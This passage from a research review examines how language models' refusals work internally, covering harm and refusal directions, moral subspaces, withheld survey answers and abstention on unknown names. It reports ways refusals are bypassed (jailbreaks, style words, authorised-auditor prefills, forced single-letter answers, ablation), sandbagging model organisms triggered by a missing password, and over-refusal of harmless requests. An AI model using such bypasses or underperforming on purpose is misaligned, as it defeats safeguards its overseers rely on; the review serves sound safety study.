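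Changing the harm signal changes both the model's judgment and its refusals, but changing the refusal signal can change the reply without changing the judgment. Recognition of harm therefore looks like an input to a later decision about whether to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do, as one would expect if several harm detectors feed a common refusal path.

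### Recognised harm without a refusal

If recognizing harm is only an input to the refusal decision, a model can recognize harm and still answer. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusal, lowered the refusal signal while the harm signal stayed high. Fine-tuning (further training) that taught models to accept harmful requests also left the harm signal largely unchanged. A detector they built from Qwen2's harm signal correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

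Other researchers have found the same gap. In *SafeDepth* (2026), 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) report in *Minionese* that when jailbreaks are translated, the harm is often still detectable inside the model, but the signal along the refusal direction is too weak to cause a refusal. *SEAM* (2026) found similar behaviour in agents that operate computers. Agents that reasoned before acting could connect the facts that made a task harmful and still confirm the action. Asking these agents about the harm when they were about to confirm lowered harmful confirmations by only 11.5 percentage points, and by 5.3 points in agents that did not reason first.

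These results show that a readable harm signal is not enough to block an answer. They don't rule out a veto with a high threshold, because the model may refuse only when the signal is stronger than the level at which a researcher's detector flags harm.

### Alarming words and harmful meanings

The refusal decision also responds to vocabulary. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took 130 harmful prompts that eight models had answered and added one unrelated harm word to the end of each. Refusal rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In Qwen3.5-4B, refusal rose even on prompts where the same model, in a fresh chat, could identify the word as an accidental insertion.

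When Zhang and colleagues added especially potent trigger words to harmless prompts, 98.6% of the refusals addressed the added word as part of the request. This looks like a keyword trigger, but the model may have read the word as intentional and assessed a request that the researchers had not meant to make.

Synonyms avoid this problem because they keep the request's meaning. Among harmless prompts that a model refused, replacing one influential word with a milder synonym lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model, while replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points. Appending words that name a style, such as "poetic" or "whimsical", lowered refusal of harmful prompts by about 19 points in Qwen3.5-4B. Asking for a different style doesn't make dangerous instructions safer, so a part of the model that scored consequences should not have responded to these words.

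Training can create such triggers because harmful examples also contain harmless material. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, rewritten as a request to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally. Before safety training, a Llama 3 model refused about 4% of such rewritten requests. After training that paired harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with answers, it refused 71%. It still refused 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped details such as the cabinet.

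Harmful meaning still affects refusal more than alarming wording does. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared four groups of 120 prompts, covering harmful and harmless requests with and without alarming wording. In a logistic regression, harmful meaning multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 (coefficient 5.12) and alarming wording by about 9 (coefficient 2.20). The prompts came from existing public collections, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. The gate partly passes the evaluation test, since it tracks harmful meaning but also reacts to words that don't change that meaning.

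An internal harm signal also needs checking, because it may mostly track vocabulary. In the exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo*, Maruyama and Pace found that a harm direction in the model OLMo 3 7B could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost before training had begun, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they reworded the test prompts, the score at that early stage fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the direction had mostly been detecting vocabulary. By the end of training, it scored well on the reworded prompts too.

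### A moral subspace from pretraining and a gate from post-training

Even a gate that responds to meaning might use only a small part of what the model represents about right and wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) investigates how much it uses. Its sole author published the analysis plans in advance and released the data. The study covers four models but concentrates on OLMo-3-7B, because its developer, Ai2, releases copies saved throughout training. These copies show what formed in pretraining, when the model learned to predict general text, and what formed in post-training, which turned it into an assistant.

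Reblitz-Richardson first built a moral subspace, spanned by three directions that distinguish morally loaded text from neutral text. Each direction came from a different collection of paired texts, covering everyday actions, fables and ethical judgments. One pair contrasts a shopper who returns extra change with a shopper who merely counts it. The subspace's cosine with its final pretrained form was 0.869 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end of pretraining. The first stage of post-training rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, and the later stages left it there.

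Other work supports this timeline. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 models from four families and found that moral concepts take shape in pretraining and that post-training selectively rewires them. Moral concepts also overlap. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, an earlier paper by Reblitz-Richardson (2026), computed directions for six moral categories, including care, fairness and loyalty. The average pairwise cosine between these directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts.

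By contrast, post-training built most of the refusal gate anew. The pretrained OLMo-3 already had a direction separating the requests that the finished model would refuse from those it would answer, but its cosine with the finished gate was only 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. This cosine is still above chance, since 95% of comparable random directions fell below 0.070. Across 13 copies of the model saved late in pretraining, the earlier direction became stable without moving closer to the gate. Post-training could still have connected the new gate to the old moral subspace, because the source of a component's input cannot be inferred from the direction of its output.

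Reblitz-Richardson next compared two directions at the final input token of OLMo-3, one separating refusals from answers and one separating moral disapproval from approval. Their cosine was 0.10, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation. However, activations at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and in a space of that size roughly three in ten random pairs of directions would have a cosine within 0.10 of zero. The comparison detects no link between refusal and moral judgment, but it doesn't show that training pushed the two directions apart. Reblitz-Richardson agrees that geometry alone can't establish what refusal depends on, and ran a causal experiment to test it.

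### The interchange test

The experiment transfers information between two runs of the model and measures how much of it affects refusal. It has five steps:

1. Write pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral status, such as help with embezzling an employer's funds and help with managing them honestly. After screening, 42 pairs remained.
2. Run the model on one request, swap in activations from its partner, and record how far the state at the final token moves along the refusal direction. This is the full effect.
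3. Repeat the swap, but transfer only the part of the difference that lies in a chosen moral subspace. If h is the original activation, h′ its partner's and Pₖ the projection onto the k strongest moral directions, the swap is h → h + Pₖ(h′ − h).
4. Divide the restricted effect by the full effect. A result of 1 would mean that those k directions carry everything in the swap that affects refusal.
5. Increase k from 1 to 16, and make the same measurements for the moral-judgment direction.

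| Moral directions swapped (k) | Share of the refusal effect | Share of the judgment effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Moral judgment kept responding to more of the moral information, while refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 0.33 of the refusal effect, slightly more than swapping all 16 moral directions, and swapping random directions reproduced almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on the perception of harm and uses little of the other moral content available to the model.

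The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. In the first 23 pairs, one harm direction accounted for only about 31% of the effect. The part of the moral subspace unrelated to harm accounted for another 16%, near the limit of what the test could detect. Together, these leave more than half of the effect unexplained. The paired requests also differ in vocabulary, so some of the remainder could be the sensitivity to words that Zhang and colleagues measured.

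The contrast with judgment is also less certain than it looks in the table. The 95% confidence interval for refusal at k = 16 is 0.13 to 0.41, well below the judgment figure of 0.66. But a direct comparison of how much of each effect the moral subspace carries gave a difference of 0.21, and the interval for that difference, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling this would take about 140 pairs. The 19 pairs added to replicate the first run tested only the refusal figures, because the judgment figures come from one set of pairs used throughout.

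The test measures an internal signal, not replies, and OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the requests at the top of a scale of harmful intent. A separate experiment examined replies to 100 harmful requests. Ablating the moral-judgment direction at layer 16 raised refusal from 62% to 74%, while ablating any of five random directions changed nothing. Moral judgment may therefore influence refusal somewhat after all, or the ablated direction may overlap with the gate. Ablating the refusal direction at the same layer left moral judgment intact but did not eliminate refusals. It turned 33 answers into refusals and 17 refusals into answers. But editing the refusal direction out of the weights did eliminate refusals on a similar test.

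### Broader moral content in Llama

The full interchange test has been run and replicated only on OLMo-3, and smaller versions of the test on other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping moral content at layer 12 reproduced 85% of the refusal effect and 79% of the judgment effect. The harm direction alone reproduced 59% of the refusal effect. Refusal in Llama therefore seems to use much the same moral information as judgment.

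Ablation supports the same conclusion. Removing Llama's refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 90% to 47.5% and accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60.4%. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at about 75%. Ablating the refusal direction at half strength lowered accuracy by 8 points but left refusals at 90%. Llama's gate thus looks more like an evaluator than OLMo-3's does, but it is harder to separate from the rest of the model's moral judgment.

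The refusal decision also seems to settle early. Swapping in harmless content before layer 16 reduced Llama's refusal signal, but doing so at layer 16 had no reliable effect, even though swapping in harmful content there still raised the signal. Refusal therefore partly resembles a veto, since later evidence of harmlessness did not reliably reverse it. However, the experiment removed harmful content without adding reasons to help, so it did not test whether such reasons could override the refusal.

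The contrast between models depends partly on where the researcher intervenes. Reblitz-Richardson also tested OLMo-3 at layer 12, where its refusal share was 0.43 and its judgment share 0.53, a much smaller gap than in the main test. In Qwen2.5-7B, moral content carried 0.54 of the refusal effect and the harm direction 0.38, so the model's refusals draw on more than the harm direction. With 19 pairs, the test could not tell whether they draw on moral content as much as its judgments do.

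### Refusals that reasoning can reverse

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so further considerations can affect the decision. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model, to recall and apply safety policies in its chain of thought (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*). Reblitz-Richardson tested how much the reasoning matters by writing the start of it for the model.

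When that opening was an argument that a harmless request would assist a harmful act, GPT-OSS refused 7 of 7 requests that it did not normally refuse. When it was an argument that a harmful request was legitimate, for example because the user was an authorised safety auditor, the model complied with 6 of 10 requests that it otherwise consistently refused. In a repeat on the same ten requests, it complied with 5. The samples are very small, but refusals increased in the first case and decreased in the second.

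Yamaguchi and colleagues found that refusal depended similarly on reasoning that the models wrote themselves. They gave four reasoning models 1,946 prompts, generated five chains of thought for each, drew five answers from each chain, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. GPT-OSS's scores for answers from the same chain had an average standard deviation of 0.003, so the reasoning almost determined the outcome, although its scores varied little to begin with because it refused so often. When different chains for the same prompt led to different outcomes, the outcome usually emerged gradually during the reasoning.

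In a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. For one prompt about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.00 when the reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to commit it, and 0.98 when it began with trying to figure out how someone might commit it. The two openings describe nearly the same request, so this model seems to have reacted to a cue in its own text more than it weighed consequences.

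The GPT-OSS result counts against a hard veto but is consistent with a weighted sum, because an argument for helping reversed the refusal while the request stayed the same.

A softer veto is still possible despite this result. Learning that the user is a safety auditor might lower the model's estimate of harm below the threshold. The argument would then have changed what the evaluator was assessing, rather than outweighing its verdict. The most forceful openings also stated outright that answering was the right thing to do, and the model may have continued in line with text that it treated as its own. At least for the requests that flipped, the reversals rule out a veto that depends only on the prompt and that later reasoning cannot change.

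Measuring the harm signal while the argument takes effect would help to distinguish these explanations. If the signal stayed high as the model complied, that would suggest that other considerations had outweighed harm. If it fell, that would suggest that the model had reassessed the harm. Reblitz-Richardson tracked only the refusal signal, which moved towards compliance, but about one in five random directions moved as far. The evidence that GPT-OSS's refusals depend on harm is correlational. During the reasoning, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. Ablation didn't provide a causal check, because ablating the best single direction reversed only 4% of refusals while leaving the text coherent.

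## Answers a model computes but withholds: two studies

Checking whether a blocked answer survives inside a network is easier with multiple-choice questions than with open-ended requests, where the answer has no fixed form to look for. A researcher knows the possible answers in advance and can see which one the network favours internally while it refuses or answers wrongly. Two studies have used this approach, one with survey questions that models decline to answer and the other with factual questions that a model gets wrong once the user mentions a harmful purpose.

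### Reading an answer from a refusal

A model that declines a culturally sensitive question may lack the knowledge or may be withholding it. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur et al., 2026) tests which is true by asking 26 models 864 questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, whose 1.53 million human responses show what people in each country think. Some prompts told the model to imagine being a citizen of the country, and others asked how an average citizen would respond.

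The researchers sorted the questions into 47 benign, 788 moderate and 29 sensitive ones, based on how likely safety training is to make a model refuse them. The sensitive questions cover topics like homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

When a model answered, its score depended on the distance between its answer ŷ and the country's average response y:

score = 1 − |ŷ − y| / (y_max − y_min),

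where y_max and y_min are the ends of the response scale. A perfect match scores 1 and the largest possible error scores 0.

A refusal contains no answer ŷ, so Zahraei and colleagues calculated one from the logits for the reply's first token. These include values for "1", "2", "3" and "4" even when the reply begins "I cannot". The researchers kept only the valid options, rescaled their probabilities to sum to one, and took the expected value as ŷ. Suppose a model gives 98% probability to "I" and 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 1.2% to the four options in order. Rescaling gives 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, so the expected value is 3.3. If the average human response is 3.0, the withheld answer scores 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9.

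On almost 600,000 questions that models did answer, the option with the highest probability matched the written answer 92.5% of the time. This supports the method for answered questions, but the first token is less reliable when a model refuses. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token probabilities with written replies to opinion questions. The two disagreed up to 66.2% of the time in Llama 2 7B, and refusals were a major cause. The probabilities were also affected by superficial cues. When the prompt included a sample question that ended with "Answer: C", the first-token probabilities of Llama 2 70B favoured C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

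The survey results also depend on how the answer options are labelled. In Tulu-3-8B-DPO, reversing the order of the option labels changed the scores on the sensitive questions by 0.147 on average, and replacing the numbers with letters changed them by 0.099. Zahraei and colleagues therefore draw conclusions only from averages over many questions.

### The "alignment veto"

On the sensitive questions, the withheld answers scored 0.718 on average and the freely given answers scored 0.690. The withheld answers were more accurate in 19 of the 23 models with some alignment training. Zahraei and colleagues call this the alignment veto. In their account, safety training adds a mechanism that blocks an accurate answer at the output without erasing it from the network.

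The gap of 0.028 is small, equal to about 0.08 points on a four-point scale. The two averages also cover different mixtures of questions, because models refuse some questions more than others. An expected value, unlike a written answer, can fall between two options. A model that spread its probability evenly would have an expected value in the middle of the scale, close to the average of a divided population, and could score well without any information about the country.

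A fairer comparison uses expected values on both sides and pairs refusals with answers to the same question. By this measure, the withheld answers were more accurate by 0.025 across the 29 sensitive questions (p = 0.025) but slightly less accurate, by 0.007, on the moderate questions. Zahraei and colleagues argue that a flaw in the measurement would not affect only the sensitive questions. They also compared whole distributions of responses, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The withheld distributions were 0.259 from the human ones, compared with 0.320 for the distributions behind given answers.

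Both results could still arise if refusing merely flattens the probabilities left on the options, since human responses are usually more spread out than a model's. If a model were instead withholding knowledge of Jordanian opinion, the probabilities left on the options when it refuses should fit Jordan better than they fit other countries. In most models, this advantage was zero or slightly positive, so the withheld answers contain little that is specific to the country.

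Mislabelled refusals do not explain the gap. Human annotators found that 27.2% of 500 supposed refusals contained an answer, for example when a model said it lacked data and then estimated a 3. A rule-based screen flagged 36.5% of all refusals as doubtful, and excluding them raised the gap to 0.030.

Zahraei and colleagues chose the 29 sensitive questions themselves, so they also had three language models rate all 864 questions for sensitivity. The top quarter contained 222 questions, including the original 29. On this set the accuracy gap disappeared (−0.000, p = 0.994), and the difference between distributions shrank from 0.061 to 0.028. They conclude that the veto covers only the topics that safety training targets directly. But the same result would appear if the original gap had arisen by chance in a small sample.

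The training history gives better evidence that the knowledge survives. In OLMo-3 32B, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 18.6% after preference training and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. Meanwhile, the accuracy of the answers it still gave went from 0.599 to 0.670 to 0.667. These accuracy figures could hide a loss of knowledge if the model had stopped answering the questions it knew least about. In the 7B version, however, accuracy also improved on questions that the model answered at every stage.

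Refusals of sensitive questions fell from 24.1% to 17.6% when models were asked about an average citizen instead of being told to be one. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, refused to say as a Tunisian how much it trusted people of another religion, but it put the average Tunisian's trust at 3 on a four-point scale, close to the survey average of 2.9. Under the new framing, the answers that models still withheld were less accurate than the ones they gave, as one would expect if the accurate ones had been released. In cases like the Tunisian one, the model had the knowledge, but a question about an average citizen is a different request, so getting an answer to it doesn't show that a stronger reason to answer can overcome the block.

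### Attempts to open the gate

To test whether a gate causes the refusals, Zahraei and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. On 8 sensitive questions, they found 48 pairs of runs in which Tulu-3-8B-DPO answered a question for one country and refused it for another. Copying layer-18 activations from the answering run into the refusing run produced an answer in 42 of the 48 pairs. Copying them in the other direction produced a refusal in only 7.

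This asymmetry is hard to explain as a veto, because copied activations that carried an objection should have blocked most of the answers. A better explanation may be that refusal in this model is fragile and many kinds of disturbance can stop it. In another experiment that supports this reading, ablating the refusal direction at layer 17 of the same model eliminated refusals, but ablating random directions there also eliminated 88% of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablating the refusal direction did not significantly outperform ablating random ones at any layer.

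A switch from refusing to answering also doesn't show that the model gave the answer it had withheld. The copied activations came from a run about a different country and may have contained that country's answer.

On 20 questions, steering Llama-3.1-8B along its refusal direction varied the refusal rate between 0% and 100%. This is little evidence that steering releases withheld answers, because the unsteered model refused only 3 of the questions (15%). Most of the range came from making the model refuse questions it would otherwise have answered.

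Zahraei and colleagues also searched for a specific gate feature, but the results were inconclusive. A sparse autoencoder trained on layer 17 of Tulu-3-8B contained a feature that was active on 28.6% of sensitive questions, under 0.4% of moderate ones and no benign ones. Autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different features, so they trained 30 and removed the most selective feature from each. On sensitive questions, removing it raised the predicted answer by 0.292 scale points on average, but the change was positive in only 16 of the 30.

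Removing the feature had no effect on benign questions in any of the 30 cases, which the researchers treat as evidence that the feature is specific to sensitive topics. But removing a feature cannot change anything when the feature is inactive. The measure also records which survey number the layer-17 activations favour, not whether the model goes on to refuse. The researchers call the feature a candidate and report that it did not carry over to OLMo or Llama. They also accept that alignment training may partly counteract the model's encoding of cultural differences as well as block its expression.

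### Queries, keys and the choice of an option

The second study traces a block to particular attention heads. For each token, a head computes a query, which is a vector derived from the activations at the current position, and compares it with a key, a vector derived from the activations at each earlier position. The match between query and key is the attention score. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score for current position i and earlier position j is

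S(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations and W is a matrix that training has fixed. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

A(i, j) = exp(S(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(S(i, k)).

The head then copies information from the earlier positions in proportion to these weights.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break each score into contributions from pairs of features. If xᵢ is a sum of features fₘ with strengths aₘ, and xⱼ is a sum of features gₙ with strengths bₙ, then

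S(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘᵀ W gₙ),

plus terms for biases and for the part of the activations that the features fail to capture. Some pairs raise the score and others lower it.

They applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as it chose whether the Second World War ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. A "correct answer" feature was active on 1945. It paired positively with a query feature that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question, so a small set of heads attended to that option and copied its letter. Changing the strength of the "correct answer" feature on the options changed the model's choice.

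### Three explanations for the wrong answers

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement that the user would use the answer to cause harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without the statement but only 48.1% with it. The base model, which had not been through post-training, answered all of them correctly in both conditions. The researchers present the work as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

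An accuracy of 48.1% is what guessing would produce. A model that always chose the wrong option would score 0%, and a user who noticed could recover every answer by picking the other option. Scoring near chance hides the answers better, but it looks less like a policy of answering wrongly. The model may still not be guessing, since it could be consistently right on some questions and consistently wrong on others.

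Goel and colleagues considered three explanations:

1. The harmful statement might change which answer the model represents as correct. If so, the "correct answer" feature should move to the wrong option. The feature became weaker, but it was still stronger on the right option in 93% of cases.
2. The heads might still select the right answer, with a later component reversing the choice. In that case they should still attend mostly to the right option. Instead, they often attended more to the wrong one, so the error had already occurred when the heads copied a letter forward.
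3. Refusal features might interfere with the heads' attention. This explanation fits the measurements. The usual positive contribution from the "correct answer" feature remained, but harm-detection features on the key side paired negatively with refusal features on the query side. The two options ended up with similar scores, and the wrong one was often slightly ahead.

The first result is much better evidence of survival than the survey logits, because the right answers are known and the feature used to detect them controls the model's choice in ordinary questions.

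### The "refuse and redirect" feature

One refusal feature had especially strong negative interactions. In a broad collection of text, it was active where an assistant noticed harm in a request and offered something else, so Goel and colleagues named it "refuse and redirect". Steering against it restored accuracy to 93%. They got the same result by changing the feature only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. This narrower edit leaves the features on the answer options untouched, which shows that the feature lowers accuracy through attention.

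The feature works by lowering attention to text that registers as harmful, whether or not the text is true, rather than by suppressing the correct answer directly. Goel and colleagues compared the feature's interactions in a typical answer-selecting head with those of 1,000 random pairs of features. Its interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible, while its interaction with harm detection was 3.4 standard deviations below the average.

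Lowering both options' attention scores equally would not change the choice between them, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. Suppose the right option has a score of 3 and the wrong one a score of 1. If the head attends only to these two, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves the weights unchanged. Subtracting 3 from the right option and 1 from the wrong one gives both a score of 0 and a weight of 0.5. The harm signal can therefore produce errors in this way only if it lowers the right option's score more than the wrong one's, perhaps because the right answer is the one that would help the user cause harm.

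In one steering experiment, strengthening harm detection on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, which supports this account. However, weakening it on the right option did not reliably help. The researchers suggest that the model combines harm signals from many features and layers, so suppressing one leaves the others active. Some of the interaction also involved activity that their features did not capture. Many distributed detectors feeding one narrow refusal signal would match the arrangement that best fits ordinary refusals in chat models.

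The same feature may be involved in other kinds of withholding. It also interacted negatively with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, whom the model typically declines to diagnose and refers to a doctor. The researchers saw a similar pattern when a user wanted help with a fake invoice and the model offered a template for a genuine one. These two cases rest on observed interactions, without steering experiments to confirm them.

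### Interference or a veto

The two studies give different kinds of support for a veto.

| Test | Survey questions | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | Doubtful, since random edits also stop most refusals | Supported, since editing the queries restores answers without editing the options |
| Survival | Weak for single answers, better for knowledge across training stages | Strong, in 93% of cases |
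| No outbidding | Not tested | Not tested, but the scores are additive |
| Evaluation | Not tested | Partial, since the stated purpose matters and not only the question |

The block in Claude 3.5 Haiku is better described as interference with the selection of an answer than as a veto. The opposing features contribute to the same sum as the features that favour the right answer. In the numerical example, adding 2 to the right option's score would bring its weight back to 0.88. Strengthening the "correct answer" feature enough should therefore overcome the block, although Goel and colleagues only weakened or redirected the opposition. A veto would also need a default action, such as refusing, but the model still picks one of the options and is right about half the time.

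Attention could support something closer to a veto. When one attention score exceeds another by 10, softmax gives the lower one a weight of about 0.00005. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out that a head could use such differences to enforce a strict priority, attending to one kind of content whenever it is present and to another kind only when the first is absent. It is unknown how often heads do this, because the paper's method examines one pair of positions at a time and misses competition among several.

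Luger and colleagues also re-examined an answer-selecting head in Haiku and found that multiple-choice questions are a minor part of its function. None of the examples that activated it most were of this kind. The head seems to find whatever earlier content the model is about to repeat, such as a sentiment label or the name of a speaker in a dialogue. The harm signal thus appears to disturb a general mechanism for retrieving content rather than a dedicated gate for dangerous answers.

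Answering can also prevail over refusing. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused some of these questions when they were open-ended, but almost never when they came with four options and an instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, adding that instruction to the multiple-choice version lowered the probability of starting a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05.

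Ablating the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters in Llama lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65. The probability of starting a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while ablating random heads had little effect. Refusal did not return in Qwen. The Llama result suggests that answering and refusing compete, but most of the suppressed refusal did not come back.

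This is weaker evidence of outbidding than it may seem. At layer 11, where Llama's refusal direction was clearest, the multiple-choice versions aligned with it only about a third as strongly as the open-ended ones, and barely more than harmless questions did. The instruction seems to have prevented the refusal signal from forming, so the drive to answer had little to outbid. The ablated heads are also in layers 24 to 31, so ablating them could not restore a signal that failed to form at layer 11.

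In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) made three models answer science questions wrongly under set conditions, such as the absence of a password. With three of their four methods of inducing this, early layers recorded the condition along one direction, and a later layer used it to select an answer. Resetting that single coordinate at one layer restored the lost accuracy in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The reset had to come after the last layer that wrote the condition but before the model selected an answer, because after that the wrong letter was already stored elsewhere in the residual stream.

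The remaining method trained the models to change their whole internal state across a band of layers whenever the password was missing. Resetting the coordinate along a single direction then failed to recover the answers at any layer. But the models regained their full accuracy when Tan and colleagues inserted the attention keys and values that the password would have produced, which shows that the answers were still available.

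## Abstention by default: how a model decides it knows enough to answer

When a model is asked about a person who never appeared in its training data, it has no answer to withhold, but its training to predict text still favours a plausible guess. Developers therefore train assistants to say when they don't know. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model from the multiple-choice study, does this. They found that answering is blocked by default in any conversation, and that features for familiar names switch off the block.

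### Attribution graphs

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs, which show how features activate or inhibit one another and the output on a single prompt. To draw each graph, they replaced the model's MLP neurons with a more interpretable substitute that has 30 million features. They added error terms where the substitute's activations differed from the original's, and copied the original's attention patterns without explaining them. Then they removed connections that contributed little and manually grouped features with similar meanings.

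The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues test it by strengthening or inhibiting the features in the original model. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, which is a particular weakness here because a graph cannot show whether recognising a name changes where the model attends.

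### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised and replied that it had no record of such a sports figure. When they gave it the same question as a sentence to complete, without the chat format, it guessed pickleball.

In the graph for the apology, features related to sport push towards naming a sport. In parallel, a group of "can't answer" features pushes towards "I apologize". These features are active when an assistant questions a premise or lacks information. They are on by default because they get input from features that are active in any chat between a human and an assistant. They also get input from "unknown name" features, which a generic feature for first names helps to activate. The model therefore seems to treat names as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

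Michael Jordan's name provides that indication. It activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

The same circuit can also produce wrong answers. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it replied that it could not name one. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, but none were active for Batson. Recognising Karpathy's name suppressed the block on answering, so Haiku produced a plausible guess even though it could not identify a paper he had written.

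The interventions mostly agree with this account:

| Question about | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" and "known entity" | Names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan | Inhibit "known answer" | Sometimes replies with words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan | Activate "unknown name" | Not enough to cause a refusal |
| Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
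| Karpathy | Strongly inhibit "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually refuses |

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports that inhibiting the "unknown name" or "can't answer" features also makes Haiku invent a sport for Batkin.

Lindsey and colleagues were surprised that the intervention did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan. This result would make sense if the "can't answer" features sum their inputs, because the features for Jordan would still be inhibiting them. A bigger concern is that interesting effects required interventions much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

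### A preschooler who can't do square roots

This path can also activate when the model knows the answer. In a case study by Isaac Kauvar in the August 2025 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Haiku was told that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. It replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. When told that it was a graduate student, it correctly gave 3√3.

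In Kauvar's graph, features for role-playing as a child and a feature for problems that cannot easily be solved both strengthen "I don't know". Neither the child persona nor the difficulty feature is enough to cause abstention alone. The difficulty feature is also active when the model plays a graduate student, but the model still answers. When the model plays a preschooler and is asked for the square root of 25, the difficulty feature is inactive and the model answers. Strengthening that feature makes the preschooler persona more likely to decline.

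If persona and difficulty each had a veto, either alone would have been enough to block the answer. The results look more like two contributions that add up to pass a threshold, though a rule requiring both would fit equally well. Kauvar analysed one graph and presented the work as preliminary. The case study doesn't show whether Haiku computes 3√3 internally while playing the preschooler.

### Entity recognition in Gemma

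The Haiku study built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues asked the Gemma 2 base models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if a model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found one feature that was active mainly on known entities of all four types and another that was active mainly on unknown ones. The "unknown" feature responded to near misses such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

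These features came from the base model, but they affected refusal in the chat model. Steering the 2B chat model with the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, while removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Steering with the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. Ferrando and colleagues concluded that chat training had probably repurposed a recognition mechanism from pretraining. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

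The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Some later attention heads retrieve facts by attending to the entity's name, and steering with this feature made them attend to the name less, even for known entities. The signal that promotes abstention may therefore also prevent the model from retrieving the answer, in which case there would be no answer for a veto to block. The Haiku graphs could not have revealed an effect like this because they hold attention patterns fixed.

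### Strong steering and normal use

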